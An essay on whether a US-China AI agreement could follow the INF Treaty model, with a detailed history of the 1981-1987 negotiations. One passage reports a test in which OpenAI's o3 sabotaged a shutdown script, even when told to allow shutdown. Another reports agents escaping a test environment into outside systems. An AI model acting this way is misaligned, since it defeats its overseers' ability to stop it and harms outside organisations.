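They could also convince Beijing that the talks are a trap. McGuire reports that Chinese military strategists already see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, and think that Soviet concessions helped bring about the Soviet decline. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, writes in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) that he heard the same view in Beijing. When he mentioned the history of US-Soviet nuclear coordination, his counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Under McGuire's plan, China would have to repeat the Soviet decision that these people regard as a mistake.

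Mallaby argues that the controls have already done harm because Washington, by treating China as the main danger in 2022, gave up the chance to work with it on keeping powerful AI away from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire answers that Beijing would not have cooperated in good faith, and that American officials thought joint management with China much riskier than a clear American lead. He adds that enemies can still work together on narrow problems, as when the United States quietly cooperated with the Soviet Union on locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

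Beall's visit also offers some evidence that pressure works. His Chinese contacts complained about the controls in detail and then asked to talk about managing risks. He takes this as a sign that pressure is working, although asking for talks falls well short of accepting limits. China can also retaliate, and has already withheld critical minerals and magnets in trade disputes, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, cites fear of such retaliation as one reason Washington will probably never commit fully to strict controls.

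The hardest problem for McGuire is time. A lead measured in months can grow by at most one month per month. Even if Chinese AI progress had stopped completely in December 2026, an eight-month lead would take ten months to reach 18 months and 16 months to reach 24. If Chinese companies kept advancing at half the American pace, those times would double to 20 and 32 months, so the lead would reach 18 months in August 2028 at the earliest. Beijing would then have to accept that it had lost, and the two sides would still have to negotiate an agreement, which took six years for the INF Treaty.

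The advantage might not last that long. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the American advantage in compute in 2027, from six times what Chinese firms have to twelve times. By 2030 it could be 17 times or only 5, depending on how many chips China can make itself. Compute is not the same as a lead in months, but the best period for a deal could be short. Meanwhile, McGuire himself cites warnings from American AI companies that people could soon lose control of advanced models.

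He can reply that the controls would be useful long before any treaty. They would slow China, and the United States could use the extra months to protect its banks, hospitals and power grids. If China would refuse serious limits today anyway, the United States would lose little by waiting. This is a reasonable answer to the danger from Chinese models, but it does much less about an American model that escapes its developer's control, unless Washington uses its lead to slow its own companies down.

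### Pressure with an offer attached

NATO also used pressure, but its dual-track decision offered negotiations from the start. In 1981 Reagan added the zero option: the United States would cancel its missile deployments if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles. Moscow refused for years and walked out of the talks in 1983 when the American missiles began to arrive. McGuire's supporters can point out that the offer alone achieved nothing. But it was still open when Gorbachev changed the Soviet position, and the treaty he signed went further by also eliminating shorter-range missiles.

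McGuire would not postpone all talks, since he would hold a dialogue while applying pressure. The larger difference from the INF case is in what the other side could gain by agreeing. Moscow could get rid of the Pershing IIs by giving up its SS-20s, but under McGuire's plan Beijing could not get rid of the export controls by accepting limits on AI, because he refuses to bargain over the controls. His reason is that the Chinese delegation, he says, spent the 2024 Geneva meeting complaining about them. China's reward would have to come later, as limits on American AI.

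Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, also want to keep export controls out of the talks, but they reject McGuire's larger aim. They want experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without either side making its precautions conditional on the other's. This exchange could start even if the two sides were not at parity and neither had been defeated, but it would not bind anyone to stop building a dangerous system.

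The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib are closer to NATO's approach. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), they treated China's progress as a reason to work with it. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they argued that Beijing will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose threatening to throttle China's AI development to win an agreement under which both countries slow down.

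Beijing would have to believe that Washington would carry out the threat if Beijing refused, and hold back if Beijing agreed. Recent American policy gives it little reason to believe either. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, reversed itself in July, and in December agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200.

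## The case that a missile ban is the wrong model for AI

Sanders, MIRI and McGuire disagree about when Washington and Beijing could agree to limit AI, but all think the two governments will eventually have to. Other writers don't want an INF Treaty for AI. Some oppose any treaty that limits the technology, because they expect the United States to obey it and China to cheat. Others favour cooperation but think a ban on a class of weapon is a poor model for it, and they propose smaller or different kinds of agreements.

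### Nothing to count

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that no arms treaty could usefully limit AI. Michaela Dodge is a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. In their account, arms control works by counting weapons and capping the number. They call applying that method to AI, a general-purpose capability, a category error. A lawyer, a scammer and a biologist could all use the same model on the same day, and an inspector who visited the data centre afterwards would find nothing to distinguish the three uses. The two countries are really competing for chips, factories, engineers and electricity, which their civilian economies also need.

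*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, reaches the same conclusion by comparing AI with battleships. Negotiators in 1922 could limit navies by tonnage, but AI has no such unit. A model's parameter count is a poor guide to its ability, and a laboratory that obeyed a treaty would look much like one that broke it. R Street therefore advises American officials to talk to China but not to sign any agreement.

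This argument is largely right about AI models themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union could abolish a class of missile partly because missiles like the SS-20 had no use except as weapons. Whether governments could count chips instead, as MIRI proposes, is a separate question. Dodge and Hochberg say they couldn't. But they want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, cloud computing, software, manufacturing tools and skilled people, which would also require someone to keep track of chips.

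Dodge and Hochberg concede that the current controls leak. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg take this as evidence that nobody could enforce a treaty. But leaks are just as much a problem for a blockade, which has to work without China's consent or inspectors in Chinese data centres. Their best answer would be that a blockade still slows China down when some chips get through, while a treaty that one side evades slows only the side that complies.

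### A law that binds one side

That answer depends on their second argument, which is about law. In the United States, courts and agencies enforce treaties, so American companies would more or less obey one on AI. In China, Dodge and Hochberg write, the Communist Party would make sure that companies did not. They think Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, and because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They add that under a ban, only the side that cheats gains experience with the banned weapon.

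Their precedents are the Soviet Union and Germany, which broke the Versailles Treaty's limits on its forces while the other powers knew and did nothing. R Street adds two more. Japan openly left the naval treaties after its partners had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest germ warfare programmes in history. R Street argues that in each case the countries that complied ended up worse off.

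American companies respond quickly to their government. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a vaguely worded letter that subjected its newest models to export controls, and the company withdrew the models from public use. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) points out that Chinese open-weight models now face fewer restrictions in the United States than American models do.

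Beijing, however, makes the same complaint about Washington. Each government suspects that the other would write rules for its rival and exempt itself. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a post demanding that the United States first prove that any rules would bind American companies, and suggesting third-party audits. Many observers read the post as a list of Chinese conditions.

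### What supporters of a treaty reply

Arms treaties include inspections because of this kind of distrust. The Soviet Union had no independent courts to hold its leaders to the INF Treaty, but it still destroyed 1,846 missiles while Americans watched. Russia later broke the treaty, but only after the inspections had ended. This is some evidence that a state that doesn't respect the law at home can still keep an agreement that its rival can check.

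The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so it is weak evidence against a treaty that has them. The United States also gave up little by joining, since President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. Versailles is harder to dismiss as a precedent, because the Allies knew that Germany was cheating and better inspection would not have helped them. An AI treaty would need governments willing to act on what inspectors found, which is why MIRI's draft provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

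Inspection answers Dodge and Hochberg's argument only if inspectors can detect a forbidden training run. If they couldn't, an honest country would fall behind a dishonest one, even if both were willing to admit inspectors.

Supporters also reply that having no agreement is dangerous. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the two governments need a shared interest but not mutual trust, and that the greater risk is putting off talks about a slowdown until it is too late. It thinks Beijing has a selfish reason to listen, because an AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the party probably worries more about a hurried American laboratory than about Chinese ones. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan (2026), Biden's national security adviser, similarly writes that neither country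 can safely race ahead without engaging the other on the dangers.

Dodge and Hochberg supply some evidence for this themselves. They describe a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research tested whether AI models would let someone shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven runs. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that controlling the spread of the best models is extremely important. But they also want the United States to go "as quickly as possible", although the model that resisted shutdown was American.

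Complying alone does not always put a country at a disadvantage. The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to publish their research on alignment, meaning methods for making a model pursue the aims its developers intend. If the United States published its research and China did not, Chinese companies could still use the American methods to make their own models safer, which would benefit Americans too. This reasoning does not extend to a cap on capability, because a country that complied alone could fall behind.

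### Telling the other side about accidents

R Street values crisis channels for the same reason it values the Cold War hotline, which is that they keep enemies in contact without limiting either side. But because the Treasury is in charge on the American side, R Street fears that finance officials will look for a signed commitment to announce at a summit.

Some supporters of cooperation also want to begin with modest steps. Singer (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* that the American debate is stuck between people who want full treaties and people who think China will cooperate only when it is desperate. Singer, who works on China at the Carnegie Endowment, notes that neither country can yet test with confidence whether a model is safe. Negotiators would struggle to write a treaty on safe models without such a test.

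The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on is a modest step that sets no limits and has no means of enforcement. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, therefore prefers to judge it as a confidence-building measure. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the chance that an accident leads to war. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for example, 35 countries agreed to give three weeks' notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. They could still hold any exercises they liked, but their neighbours were less likely to mistake one for an invasion.

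*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how such a channel might run. The two governments would use it for sudden events in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, and which endanger life or property so badly that they need an urgent, large-scale response. The State Department and the US government's AI testing centre could run the American side, and China's foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI there, could run the Chinese side. The staff would exchange routine messages between emergencies so that they already knew each other and the procedure.

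Godek and Elmgren's related proposal, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, adds regular meetings to agree on definitions and to review each incident afterwards.

OpenAI's accident in the summer of 2026 is the kind of event they have in mind. Its AI agents broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the agents had entered a Chinese bank's systems instead, Beijing might have suspected an American attack. Quickly sending Beijing a message with technical details could have made retaliation less likely.

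The message would help only if Beijing believed it. The channel would exclude deliberate attacks by either state, but a government under attack may not know whether the attack was deliberate and would have only its rival's word for it. Beijing would also have to answer the call. China did not answer American calls on the existing hotline after the bombing of its Belgrade embassy in 1999 or the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001. A separate defence line requires 48 hours' notice. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who explains that Chinese officials avoid speaking to Americans until their leaders have settled on a response, which can take days.

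Elmgren and Koh hope that civilian agencies would be quicker than the armed forces and less exposed to political quarrels. Their channel might stop some accidents from becoming crises. It would make accidents less likely only through what the two sides learned from earlier ones, and it would not limit what either country could build.

### Rules for encounters between machines

An episode in spring 2026 suggests why an incident channel might not be enough. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays a CNN report that American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because they believed it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot to help identify the cargo, and the chatbot had got it wrong. Aircraft were already in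 the air when a closer review found the mistake. Nobody would have used an incident channel before that review, because the Americans did not yet know there was an AI incident.

A rule about how forces behave could have applied earlier. The best-known precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow in May 1972. During the 1960s their ships and aircraft had harassed each other at close range, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The agreement required commanders to keep clear of the other side's formations and barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at its ships. Commanders also had to signal their intentions with agreed codes, and governments had to announce dangerous exercises in advance. Naval officers met every year to review complaints. Neither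 navy gave up any ships, and the agreement stayed in force even when relations were at their worst in the early 1980s.

The 1972 rules assumed that a human commander would read the signals. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a project to write comparable rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft over the next 5 to 15 years. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) asks what should happen if one country's drone ship collides with another's, or if an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target. Rules for drone ships might specify how close they may come to a foreign warship, how they should identify themselves and when a person must take control.

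Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University have proposed rules for cyber operations. Sisson would let only humans start an AI-assisted attack on the other country's nuclear command systems or its most important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems on its own, and would also protect energy, finance and health care. He asks for a common definition of "meaningful human control", since otherwise both governments could use the phrase while allowing their machines very different degrees of autonomy.

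Each side can see whether the other follows rules for ships, because a captain knows when a drone has come too close. Sisson's and Jiang's rules would be much harder to check, because a government that suffers a cyberattack can't easily tell whether a person or a program started it. CNAS also warns of Beijing's poor record on a 2015 cybersecurity agreement.

New technology could make such rules obsolete, though Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks people often exaggerate this problem. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so a rule made now could stay useful for years. The centre doubts that Cold War superpower treaties can be adapted to a world with three leading nuclear powers, and sees more promise in agreements about AI's role around nuclear weapons.

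Rules of conduct could prevent collisions and some mistaken attacks. They would not stop a terrorist from using a chatbot, and they would not apply to a company training a superintelligence in its own data centre, because the training involves no foreign ship or network until something goes wrong.

### Watching AI as doctors watch disease

Both the hotline and the missile treaty assume that two governments control the danger. Yang (2026) objects in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that this is true of nuclear weapons, which a few states keep in known places under a chain of command, but not of most AI. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers access many models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. They handle about two-thirds of the traffic in poorer countries. A flaw in one of these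 models could cause harm in Nairobi or Chicago before either government heard of it.

Yang therefore wants an early-warning system like those for infectious disease. He thinks the current channel falls far short of that, because for now it only connects Bessent with China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and has no permanent technical staff.

In public health, hospitals and laboratories report unusual cases to a national authority. If the authority judges that an outbreak could become an international emergency, it must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. The WHO can also follow up reports from other sources, so it doesn't depend entirely on governments. An AI version would presumably collect reports from developers, security firms and testing institutes on problems such as a new way around a model's safeguards, or agents that copy themselves to other computers. Technical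 staff would look for patterns and warn everyone who ran the affected models.

This suits open-weight models better than a hotline does, because nobody needs to know in advance who will misuse them. It could also reach countries that no treaty between Washington and Beijing would bind. But a warning doesn't remove copies of a model people have already downloaded, and describing a new attack may teach others how to carry it out. Singer's suggestion for technical talks would help a little with this, because the two sides would compare general approaches and keep the precise methods to themselves.

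Cooperation on disease is also an uncomfortable precedent for these two countries. CNAS lists their mutual distrust over COVID-19 among the obstacles to talks on the misuse of AI. A government that fears blame or lost trade has a reason to report an outbreak late, and would have the same reason to hide an AI accident.

Early warning works best against harms that start small and spread. MIRI's researchers fear a system that would hide its aims until people could no longer stop it. With such a system, there might be no early cases to report. A warning that one country was close to superintelligence might even speed up the other's work.

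### Restraint without a bargain

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander want governments to act earlier, when companies test and release their models. Their Brookings article adopts the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each government would learn how the other tests, for example, whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and then decide for itself what to adopt.

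Their example is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They say each side already thought this sensible for its own reasons. Diplomats negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but neither government made its compliance depend on the other's.

A larger example comes from the Cold War. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take others off its ships. He invited Moscow to respond in kind, and eight days later Gorbachev announced similar steps. No treaty required these cuts and no inspectors checked them, though the Cold War was nearly over by then.

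Dodge and Hochberg's objection largely doesn't apply to parallel restraint, because a country can't lose by complying if it only does what it would have done anyway. For the same reason, parallel restraint can cover only steps that each government has its own reasons to take. Each has good reason to stop its own models from helping terrorists, whatever the other does. But McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military field in which both would willingly forgo the advantages of AI.

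A race to superintelligence is the clearest case where separate interests are not enough. A government that feared superintelligence would gain little by stopping alone, because its rival could still build it. Bessent gave this reason when he rejected a pause on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." For stopping to be worthwhile, each side would need a promise from the other and some way to check it. The INF Treaty was that kind of bargain, and MacCarthy and Schonander deliberately leave such bargains out.

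### From small agreements to a limit

Singer thinks small agreements could prepare for larger ones. He wants the two countries to invest in verification tools now, so that later promises will be more credible. The Center for American Progress would go further and use the dialogue to define which threats from AI should make both countries slow down. That would at least connect the present talks to the race, although agreeing on a definition is much easier than slowing down when such a threat appears.

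The Cold War followed roughly this order, with the hotline opening in 1963, the two navies agreeing on their rules in 1972, and the INF Treaty coming in 1987. Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments agreed to set up three months before they signed the treaty, later carried the notices it required. But 24 years passed between the hotline and the treaty, and the order of events doesn't prove that the earlier steps made the later one possible. If superintelligence is only a few years away, negotiators who started with incident reports would have to move much faster.

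Better relations might shorten the process. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* argues that isolated deals between hostile powers won't keep people safe as AI advances. It calls for deep economic, cultural and scientific ties, which would help each country learn informally what the other was doing, supplementing any formal inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union eliminated the missiles banned by the INF Treaty without such deep ties, but an AI agreement might need them, because scientists who work together could notice a dangerous line of research long before it produced anything an inspector could count.

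## Why the Soviet Union accepted in 1987 what it had refused in 1981

In 1987 Gorbachev accepted the zero option, which Moscow had refused when Reagan first proposed it, and gave up shorter-range missiles as well. McGuire argues that Moscow did so because it had decided it could not win the arms race, and his case for putting pressure on China depends on that explanation. Historians can now test it against many Soviet documents, including notes of meetings of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. They still have no access to the archives of the Soviet General Staff, so they rely largely on memoirs and interviews to learn what the military thought.

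These were the main offers along the way:

| Date | Who proposed it | What the United States could have | What the Soviet Union could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | United States (the zero option) | None of the 572 missiles planned for Europe | No SS-20s, SS-4s or SS-5s |
| 1982 | Soviet Union | 300 missiles and aircraft in Europe by 1990, counting British and French ones | 300 missiles and aircraft in Europe by 1990 |
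| Summer 1982 | The two chief negotiators, privately | 75 cruise missile launchers in Europe, no Pershing IIs | 75 SS-20 launchers in Europe, 90 in Asia |
| Early 1983 | United States | 450 warheads worldwide | 450 warheads worldwide |
| Autumn 1983 | Soviet Union | None of the 572 missiles | 572 fewer warheads than it had |
| October 1986 | Both leaders, at Reykjavik | None in Europe, 100 warheads on American territory | None in Europe, 100 warheads in Asia |
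| Summer 1987 | Both governments | None with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | None with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |

### An offer that many expected Moscow to refuse

Schmidt's speech in London on 28 October 1977 was partly a complaint about Washington. The Americans and Soviets were negotiating limits on intercontinental missiles, but no talks covered the SS-20, which could reach only Europe and Asia. The closer the two sides came to parity in intercontinental missiles, the more the Soviet lead in missiles like the SS-20 mattered.

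Moscow seems to have given little thought to how Europeans would react to the new SS-20 missile. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, cite a former official in the party's defence industry department who told American interviewers that a handful of men in charge of defence and arms production had decided to deploy the missile without expert advice and under heavy pressure from the design bureaus and factories.

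NATO's dual-track decision of 1979 set a deadline of late 1983 for the talks. If they had failed by then, NATO would start putting Pershing IIs in West Germany, and cruise missiles there and in Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021) argue in *The INF Treaty of 1987*, a collection of essays by historians, that the decision was at least as much about the credibility of the alliance as about the Soviet threat. One contributor writes that Britain's aim was to get the new missiles, and that it accepted arms control in order to do so.

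Reagan announced the zero option on 18 November 1981, twelve days before formal talks opened in Geneva. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, had devised it. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, had doubts but supported it because it would put Moscow on the defensive in the contest for European opinion. Under the proposal, the Soviet Union would have had to destroy hundreds of missiles already in service, while the United States gave up missiles it had not yet deployed. Many people concluded that its designers wanted Moscow to refuse.

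Reagan was probably sincere about Perle's plan, even if it served the Pentagon as propaganda. Gassert and colleagues write that he loathed nuclear weapons, hoped to abolish them, and built up American forces partly to get the Soviet Union to negotiate.

The Soviet Union rejected the zero option soon after the United States put it into a draft treaty in February 1982. It proposed instead to cap missiles and aircraft in Europe at 600 a side by 1985 and 300 by 1990, but it counted British and French forces on the Western side, which left hardly any room for new American missiles.

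### The walk in the woods and the walkout

In the summer of 1982, the chief American and Soviet negotiators in Geneva, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise of their own on a walk in the Jura mountains. The United States would give up the Pershing II and limit itself to 75 cruise missile launchers in Europe. The Soviet Union would keep 75 SS-20 launchers there and 90 in Asia. Each American launcher held four single-warhead missiles, and each SS-20 carried three warheads. The United States would therefore have had 300 warheads in Europe to the Soviet Union's 225, but the Soviet warheads would have arrived in minutes and the American ones in hours.

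Both governments rejected the plan. Perle and his colleagues in the Pentagon objected to any deal that left SS-20s in Europe while blocking American deployments, and Reagan told Nitze that he would not back the plan. By refusing, the Soviet Union passed up a chance to keep the Pershing II out of Europe while retaining 165 SS-20 launchers.

In March 1983 Reagan complicated the negotiations by announcing the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to research weapons, some of them in space, that would shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. The two sides came no closer to a deal in Geneva that year. The United States proposed equal ceilings of 450 warheads and later 420. The Soviet Union was willing to remove warheads but insisted that NATO deploy no new missiles. The first Pershing IIs reached West Germany in November, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

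### Gorbachev and Reykjavik

Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko all died in office between November 1982 and March 1985, when Gorbachev took over. Zubok finds in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that the Politburo already wanted to resume arms talks by then, mainly because it worried about SDI and the Pershing II. Some officials thought an agreement on strategic missiles and missiles in Europe was the most likely to succeed, but the General Staff and its allies in the foreign ministry put SDI first.

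In January 1986 Gorbachev publicly proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. The first stage would halve both sides' strategic forces and remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe. The plan came from the General Staff under Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, its drafters, like those of the zero option, thought the other side would almost certainly refuse and the offer would make good propaganda. If the Americans accepted, the Soviet Union would still have the larger conventional army in Europe. Gorbachev took the plan seriously, and by adopting a proposal from the military he made it awkward for the military to oppose deep cuts later.

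By the autumn the two sides' positions on Europe were close. A White House table of their positions before Reykjavik, held in the Reagan Library, shows that both would have accepted 100 warheads each in Europe. They disagreed about how many the Soviet Union could keep in Asia and whether any of the American warheads could be on Pershing IIs.

Gorbachev went further when he met Reagan in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* describes how Gorbachev rejected the negotiating instructions that Akhromeyev and two senior diplomats had drafted. He largely followed his foreign policy adviser, Anatoly Chernyaev, who wanted to stun Reagan with bold proposals. Gorbachev offered to remove all Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe if the Americans did the same, and stopped insisting that British and French weapons be counted. The two leaders agreed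 that each side would keep no intermediate-range missiles in Europe and 100 warheads elsewhere. They talked seriously about abolishing all nuclear weapons.

None of this became an agreement that weekend, because Gorbachev made all of it conditional on Reagan confining SDI research to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, a presidential order that Reagan signed after the meeting, says that Moscow had bundled every nuclear issue into a single package aimed at "killing" SDI.

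### Dropping the link to missile defence

The Soviet defence ministry had accepted the removal of the missiles from Europe only in exchange for limits on SDI. A separate treaty on the missiles would therefore mean making that concession without getting any limits on SDI in return. Gorbachev took more than four months to decide to sign one.

An unofficial American delegation that included Henry Kissinger visited Moscow in early February 1987 and told Soviet leaders that they would make no progress with the package. On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, sent him a long memorandum that drew on the visit. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty 1987-2019* (2019), a guide to the declassified documents, calls it the most powerful argument for separating the issues. Yakovlev wrote mostly about American politics. He argued that the Republican right was strong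 and that Reagan had been weakened by the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and passed the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. If Gorbachev wanted any arms treaty before Reagan left office, Yakovlev wrote, he would have to make a striking offer now. He added that the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear testing, and that a bold initiative would limit the damage to its image in Europe.

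The Politburo agreed the next day. The National Security Archive's record of the session, *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*, shows the veteran diplomat Andrei Gromyko suggesting taking the SS-20s out of the package, though he admitted this would be "a step backwards". Gorbachev had probably settled the matter with a few colleagues beforehand. Even Sergei Sokolov, the defence minister, spoke in favour. Gorbachev announced the decision on 28 February, and a CIA chronology of the talks shows that the Americans had a draft treaty ready by 4 March.

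### From Europe to everywhere

George Shultz, the American secretary of state, went to Moscow in April 1987. He wanted the treaty to cover missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 km. The Soviet Union had these missiles and the United States had none in service, so Shultz demanded the right to build up to the Soviet level. Gorbachev replied that he would rather eliminate them all.

Gorbachev's most controversial concession was to include the SS-23, a new mobile missile that the Soviet army called the Oka and had tested only to 400 km. Akhromeyev would normally have attended the talks, but Gorbachev invited him only after the discussion of the shorter-range missiles had ended, and nobody told him what had happened. Sokolov called the decision a "state crime". At the end of May a West German teenager, Mathias Rust, flew a light aircraft past Soviet air defences and landed next to Red Square, which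 gave Gorbachev a reason to replace Sokolov with a more loyal defence minister.

The military's grievance was weaker than it looked. Savranskaya and Blanton found papers for a meeting of senior Soviet officials on 16 October 1987, in which the drafters reported that a modified Oka could fly up to 600 km and recommended not telling the Americans. Shultz had been right to suspect that the missile belonged in the treaty. Because the negotiators listed existing missiles by name, the treaty covered the Oka despite its low tested range.

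The plan to eliminate both classes of missile, known as "double zero", divided NATO. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, feared that Gorbachev was luring Europe into giving up nuclear weapons. She dropped her objections in May, shortly before a general election. In West Germany the issue nearly broke up the coalition of Schmidt's successor, Helmut Kohl. NATO accepted double zero in June. Gorbachev told the Politburo on 9 July that he would also give up the missiles in Asia, which ended the allowance of 100 warheads per side agreed at Reykjavik.

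The remaining dispute was over 72 Pershing IA missiles, which belonged to the West German armed forces but carried American warheads. Moscow wanted them eliminated, but the Americans refused to bargain over an ally's weapons. So on 26 August Chancellor Kohl announced that West Germany would scrap its missiles once the superpowers had destroyed theirs, which meant the treaty did not have to mention them.

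In October Gorbachev nearly delayed the INF Treaty again. He pressed Shultz for progress on a separate treaty to halve strategic weapons, called the Americans' position "foggy" and refused to set a date for a summit in Washington. A week later he wrote to Reagan proposing early December. Rowny, an American general who advised on the talks, recalled that 36 issues were still open in late October.

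The signing went ahead in December. Former president Richard Nixon, Kissinger and other prominent Republicans complained that the treaty removed nuclear weapons from Europe and left the Soviet Union with its advantage in tanks and troops. The Senate still approved it in May 1988, 93 to 5.

### NATO's missiles

Many of the Americans who took part credit Western resolve for the Soviet reversal. Rowny wrote that by Reykjavik "six years of firmness and patience" were beginning to produce results. If NATO had not deployed its missiles, the Soviet Union could have kept its SS-20s without giving anything up in return. The Soviet side came to see this as well. Gromyko, who had been foreign minister when the SS-20 was deployed, told the Politburo on 8 October 1986 that the deployment had been "a major error in our European policy", according to a text of the meeting that Der Spiegel published and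 National Review reproduced.

Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington for 24 years, disagreed with the Americans about what pressure had achieved. He wrote in his memoirs that "Reagan's belligerence backfired." Moscow stopped making proposals and prepared for a long confrontation. The Soviet walkout from the talks in 1983 supports his account, at least for the early years.

Andropov and Chernenko were both gravely ill, and a healthier leader might have returned to negotiations sooner, though it is hard to know how much their illness mattered. But the American missiles were the same in 1984 as in 1987, so while they explain what Gorbachev had to gain by agreeing, they can't by themselves explain why Moscow refused in one year and agreed in the other.

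### The fear of a sudden strike

Moscow stood to gain most from the removal of the Pershing II. On 4 October 1986, while preparing for the Reykjavik summit, Gorbachev called it "a gun pressed to our temple", and he used almost the same image in his memoirs. Soviet planners feared that the missile could kill the country's leaders before they had time to respond.

Soviet officials and Western peace campaigners said the missile would arrive in five to eight minutes, while NATO's specialists said 15 to 20. Gassert and colleagues report that in 1983 West German diplomats found a reason for the gap. The Warsaw Pact's detection systems were poorer than NATO's and could confirm a launch only after about ten minutes, so Soviet leaders would have had much less warning than the flight time suggests. American specialists thought the missile lacked the range and accuracy for such an attack, but they never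 convinced Moscow.

The fear was evidently real. Savranskaya and Blanton say it is why the Soviet military supported the treaty despite its anger over the Oka. The fear also makes an unequal treaty look more sensible, since no Soviet missile of this class threatened Washington in the same way.

The Pershing II deployment may explain why Moscow wanted a deal after 1983, but it doesn't explain why Gorbachev held out for limits on SDI in October 1986 and stopped doing so in February 1987. Moscow could have prevented the deployment by accepting the zero option in 1981 or the walk in the woods plan in 1982, on much better terms than it got later. Soviet leaders may have hoped then that public protest would keep the missiles out of Europe without Soviet concessions. Once the missiles were there, that hope was gone, and only a treaty could remove them.

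### The cost of the arms race

Gorbachev and Chernyaev wanted to spend less on weapons so that they could reform everything else. In the text published in National Review, Gorbachev tells the Politburo that the arms race is "overloading our economy" and adds, "If they force a second arms race on us, we will be finished." Chernyaev had written in his diary that January that the country could not recover without shedding that burden.

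This is strong evidence that economic strain made Gorbachev want to end the arms race in general, but the strain explains this particular treaty less well. The missiles the two countries destroyed made up only 3 to 4 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons, according to estimates that Gassert and colleagues collect. Moscow had already paid for the SS-20s and the Okas, and had to pay again to destroy them. A treaty on strategic forces would have saved far more money, and that was the treaty Gorbachev really wanted.

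Gorbachev also gave these warnings of ruin to persuade the Politburo to let him make concessions. Yakovlev, writing privately to Gorbachev, whom he didn't need to frighten, based his case for the separate treaty on American politics and European opinion.

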